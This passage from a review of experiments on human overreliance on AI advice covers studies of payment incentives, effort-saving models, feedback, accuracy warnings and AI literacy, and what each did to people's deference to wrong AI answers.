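The researchers picked details that people rarely write about online, so that a language model would be likely to invent an answer. The model they used, Step 3.5 Flash, almost always did. Participants consulted it live in the first experiment. In the other four, they saw one of three responses saved from that experiment for each question.

In much research on reliance, it is hard to tell careless deference from sensible delegation. If an AI is right 90% of the time and a person is right 30% of the time, the person does well to copy it without thinking. Giving participants advice that is nearly always wrong avoids this problem, because copying it lowers their scores and so can't be defended as efficient delegation to a reliable tool.

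But participants didn't know the AI was so bad at these questions. When the researchers tried GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, all three failed on the hardest question but often got the others right. Someone used to models like these could reasonably have expected good advice. Investors in the trust game could compare the advice with a partner's record, whereas many people answering film questions had only a vague memory or none. The experiments are therefore better evidence that deferring to AI can be costly than that people ignore evidence in front of them.

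Some participants gave up answers they would otherwise have got right. Among those who were not playing for money, 27.5% of answers were correct without AI and 9.2% with it. The second figure is close to the score of about 11% that someone would have got by copying the main point of every response. Of the 18 saved responses, one described a turtle as green and another described the team's uniform as white with blue trim, and the researchers accepted "green" and "white" as correct.

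### What payment changed

People in the first two experiments were not paid for accuracy. Access to AI cut the share of questions they declined to answer from 36% to 6% in one experiment and from 44% to 3% in the other.

Studies 2 to 4 varied payment. Half the participants gained 10 cents for each correct answer, lost 10 cents for each wrong one, and neither gained nor lost money if they declined to answer. A risk-neutral person should therefore answer only when more likely to be right than wrong. Study 3 added a reminder of the stakes to every question, and Study 4 showed the AI's advice automatically rather than on request.

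| Study | AI advice | Declined, unpaid | Declined, paid | Correct, unpaid | Correct, paid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | none | 17% | 21% | 28% | 33% |
| 2 | on request | 1% | 2% | 10% | 17% |
| 3 | none | 32% | 41% | 28% | 27% |
| 3 | on request | 2% | 8% | 11% | 16% |
| 4 | none | 35% | 39% | 27% | 27% |
| 4 | automatic | 1% | 7% | 7% | 14% |

Payment reduced reliance. In Study 2 it lowered average requests for advice from 5.44 to 4.93 out of six, and raised accuracy among people with access to AI from 10% to 17%. But paid participants without AI got 33% right, so payment restored less than half of the accuracy lost with AI. Study 3 gave similar results, with requests falling from 5.27 to 4.53.

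Having AI cost participants a lot relative to the stakes. Someone who declined every question would have lost nothing. If every question that was neither answered correctly nor declined counts as wrong, the averages in Study 2 imply that paid participants without AI lost about 7 cents over six questions, and those with it lost 38 cents. In Studies 3 and 4, the losses were 3 or 4 cents without AI and 36 to 39 cents with it.

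Marcoccia and colleagues predicted that payment would make people decline questions more often, and that AI would weaken this effect. They found no significant weakening in any of the three studies. Payment raised the share of questions declined by at most nine percentage points, whether or not people had AI, while access to AI lowered it by 16 to 33 points.

Payment must have led people to override the AI's advice more often, as well as discouraging them from asking for it. In Study 4 everyone was shown the advice, yet payment still doubled accuracy from 7% to 14%. Paid participants may have looked up some answers elsewhere, which the researchers didn't record. But people without AI had as much reason to do so, and payment did not raise their accuracy in Studies 3 and 4.

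Participants' confidence may explain why so few declined to answer. In Study 2, unpaid participants rated their confidence at an average of 29.6 out of 100 without AI and 75.9 with it. Paid participants averaged 37.7 without AI and 73.5 with it. A penalty for wrong answers deters people from answering only if they feel unsure, and participants with AI felt fairly sure even though they got most questions wrong.

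Ten cents is a small incentive, and a larger one might have a larger effect. The study also had no human adviser for comparison, so a confident-sounding answer from any source might have had the same effect.

### Saving effort and trusting the AI

Holstein, Hemmer and colleagues (2026), in *When Thinking Pays Off*, offer a model that helps to explain why payment works only partly. Suppose a person earns γ for a correct decision, loses β for a wrong one, and finds working out an answer as unpleasant as losing λ. The AI is right with probability P_AI, and the person would be right with probability P_H. A rational person then follows the AI when

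P_AI ≥ P_H − λ / (γ + β)

With 10 cents to gain or lose and an effort cost of 2 cents, the last term is 2/20, or 0.1. The person should accept the AI's answer even if it is ten percentage points less likely to be right than their own. With a dollar to gain or lose, the term falls to 0.01. Higher stakes should therefore reduce overreliance that comes from trying to save effort.

But higher stakes don't correct a mistaken belief about P_AI. Someone who thinks an AI is right 90% of the time, when it is actually right 10% of the time, will want to follow it more as the stakes rise. This matters for the trust game, where deferring to the AI saves an investor only the few seconds it takes to read a partner's short record. If investors deferred because they thought the AI understood people better than they did, raising the stakes might not help much.

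Holstein and colleagues also tested whether a bonus for thinking independently would reduce reliance. They gave 180 people five minutes to classify up to 30 distorted images. For each image, participants saw an AI's suggestion and how confident it was, then chose either to accept it or to classify the image themselves. The researchers divided them into three equal groups with different payment schemes:

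- The comparison group earned 6p for every correct answer.
- The flat-bonus group earned 3p for every correct answer, plus 3p if they had chosen to classify the image themselves.
- The targeted-bonus group earned 3p for every correct answer, plus 6p for classifying an image themselves when the AI's confidence was low.

The comparison group accepted 50.5% of suggestions without attempting the task, while the group with the flat bonus accepted 13.0% and the group with the targeted bonus 19.9%. But accuracy barely changed. It was 64.3% in the comparison group, 63.2% with the flat bonus and 65.3% with the targeted one. The targeted bonus helped most on images that people classify better than the AI, raising accuracy from 49.9% to 57.3%.

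These accuracy gains are less certain than the drop in reliance. Holstein and colleagues report the overall gain from the targeted bonus as highly significant, but it is only 0.09 standard deviations. With 60 people in each group, a conventional comparison would not detect an effect that small. Participants with the targeted bonus also worked more slowly, completing an average of 23.6 images, compared with 25.4 in the comparison group. Multiplying by average accuracy gives roughly 15 correct answers per person with the bonus and 16 without it.

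The flat bonus also encouraged people to exploit it. Participants offered the bonus often chose to classify an image themselves but then gave the AI's answer, at a rate of 45% compared with 17% in the comparison group. Some may have agreed with the AI, but others wrote that they did this just to collect the bonus. An employer who paid staff for disagreeing with AI, or for appearing to think independently, could have the same problem.

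### Learning from mistakes

Shaw and Nave (2026) combined payment with feedback in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*. Participants solved puzzles in which the first answer that comes to mind is usually wrong. They could use an assistant based on GPT-4o. Hidden instructions made it give the correct answer to some puzzles and the tempting wrong answer to others.

In Shaw and Nave's first experiment, with 359 people, those without the AI assistant solved 45.8% of the puzzles. Those with it solved 71.0% when its answer was correct and 31.5% when it was wrong. People consulted it about half the time, and when they did, they followed its wrong answers 79.8% of the time. Shaw and Nave call adopting an AI's answer with little scrutiny "cognitive surrender".

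In their third experiment, they offered some of the 450 participants 20 cents and an entry in a $20 lottery for each correct answer, and told them immediately after each puzzle whether they had been right. Among people who consulted the assistant, this raised the share of its wrong answers that they rejected from 20.0% to 42.3%. It also raised the share of correct answers that they followed from 87.6% to 92.2%, so they had become better at telling good advice from bad, not just more suspicious.

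Payment and feedback did not reduce the harm from bad advice and may have increased it. They raised accuracy from 30.7% to 45.5% when the assistant was wrong, but they also raised it from 42.4% to 64.2% on a puzzle that participants had to solve without the assistant. The gap between working alone and having a faulty assistant therefore grew from about 12 percentage points to 19. The same people received both payment and feedback, so the experiment can't separate their effects.

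In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) varied feedback separately. Participants answered 30 questions on subjects such as physics and probability, then discussed five of them with an adviser and could change their answers. In the first four conversations, an AI adviser argued for the right answer every time, half the time or never, depending on the group. The fifth conversation was used to measure how much influence the adviser had by then.

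When participants learned the correct answer after each conversation, a consistently helpful AI persuaded them 67% of the time and a consistently wrong one 21% of the time. Without this feedback, the helpful AI persuaded them 38% of the time and the wrong one 48%. Participants learned from the AI's repeated mistakes only when they were told about them. Committing to an answer beforehand didn't prevent the AI from changing their minds either, since everyone had answered the questions before discussing them.

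Jones and colleagues also found that reliance tended to start high and fall as people saw errors, instead of building up as the AI proved helpful. An investor who receives a single piece of advice therefore gets it when reliance is likely to be highest. In a further experiment with feedback, people relied on AI advisers 83% of the time and on human advisers 65%. This result fits the original trust-game finding better than Voorter's retest does.

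Even over many rounds, investors in the trust game would find it hard to learn that advice to keep the money was bad. If they follow it, they never see what the partner would have done, so they could go on trusting an adviser that is far too pessimistic about people.

### Warnings and facts about accuracy

Klingbeil and colleagues recommended improving people's AI literacy and calibrating their trust to match the AI's reliability. The simplest way to try to calibrate trust is to warn people to be sceptical.

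Peters and Scharlau (2025), in *Interacting with fallible AI*, tested such a warning on 131 people. Participants sorted 216 images into two categories, such as real photographs and AI-generated fakes. At least a day later, they sorted the same images again with advice that supposedly came from an AI. The accuracy of the advice started at about 90%, fell in stages to 45%, and then returned to 90%. The three best performers in each laboratory experiment won €40, and the online experiments had a similar bonus.

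The researchers told everyone that the AI was good at the task but could make mistakes. They also told one group that human intuition is a useful guide to the AI's errors, and to stay cautious and decide for themselves when to rely on the AI. This group accepted 44% of the wrong advice, and the other group accepted 46%. When wrong advice contradicted people's answers from the first session, they switched to the advice 34% of the time with the stronger warning and 35% of the time without it.

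The stronger warning also slightly reduced how much people benefited from correct advice, so overall they did no better and perhaps a little worse. This suggests that urging people to be more careful adds little when they already know the AI can err, as both groups did. It doesn't show that giving no warning at all would work just as well.

People can't learn from a general warning which advice to reject or how much to discount the rest. Specific information about accuracy can work better, as it did in the lie-detection experiment described earlier.

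Researchers could use the same approach in the trust game by telling some investors how often the AI had correctly predicted whether a partner would share. Investors who knew the AI was right only 60% of the time would have little reason to follow its advice when the partner's record strongly suggested the opposite. If they still followed it, mistaken beliefs about the AI's accuracy would be less likely to explain their overreliance.

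### What AI literacy changes

AI literacy usually means being able to evaluate AI critically and use it effectively, which includes understanding when and why it fails. In *Beneficial Mistrust in Generative AI?*, Leffrang, Passlack and colleagues (2025) studied how AI literacy affects people's use of advice in an online programming experiment. AI-literate people took less of both good and bad advice, but the reduction was larger for bad advice.

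The researchers had expected AI literacy to make people more selective, so that they would take less bad advice and then relatively more good advice later. Their plan for the experiment, *Beneficial Mistrust in Generative AI*, gives the example of a coding assistant that can't access a data file and so guesses the names of its columns. Someone who understands AI should realise that the assistant lacked information, reject the faulty code, and remain willing to use good advice on the next task.

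AI-literate people may also have been better programmers who needed less help of any kind. If so, their reluctance may partly reflect confidence in their own work, and teaching other people about AI wouldn't necessarily make them as reluctant.

Evidence on whether teaching AI literacy reduces overreliance is mixed. *Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (2026) reports that an AI literacy intervention improved how students regulated their use of a language model in a science task. But it also cites a 2025 preprint titled *Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations*.

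Learning about AI can even increase reliance. In an experiment by Pinski and colleagues, described in Leffrang's plan, people who read about AI delegated more decisions to it, by 14 percentage points. The AI generally improved performance, so delegating more was probably wise. But people can do well in an experiment without judging the advice, by trusting all of it when most is good or none of it when most is bad, as in the film questions. To tell whether training has improved people's judgement, researchers need to offer both good and bad advice and test whether participants get better at telling them apart.
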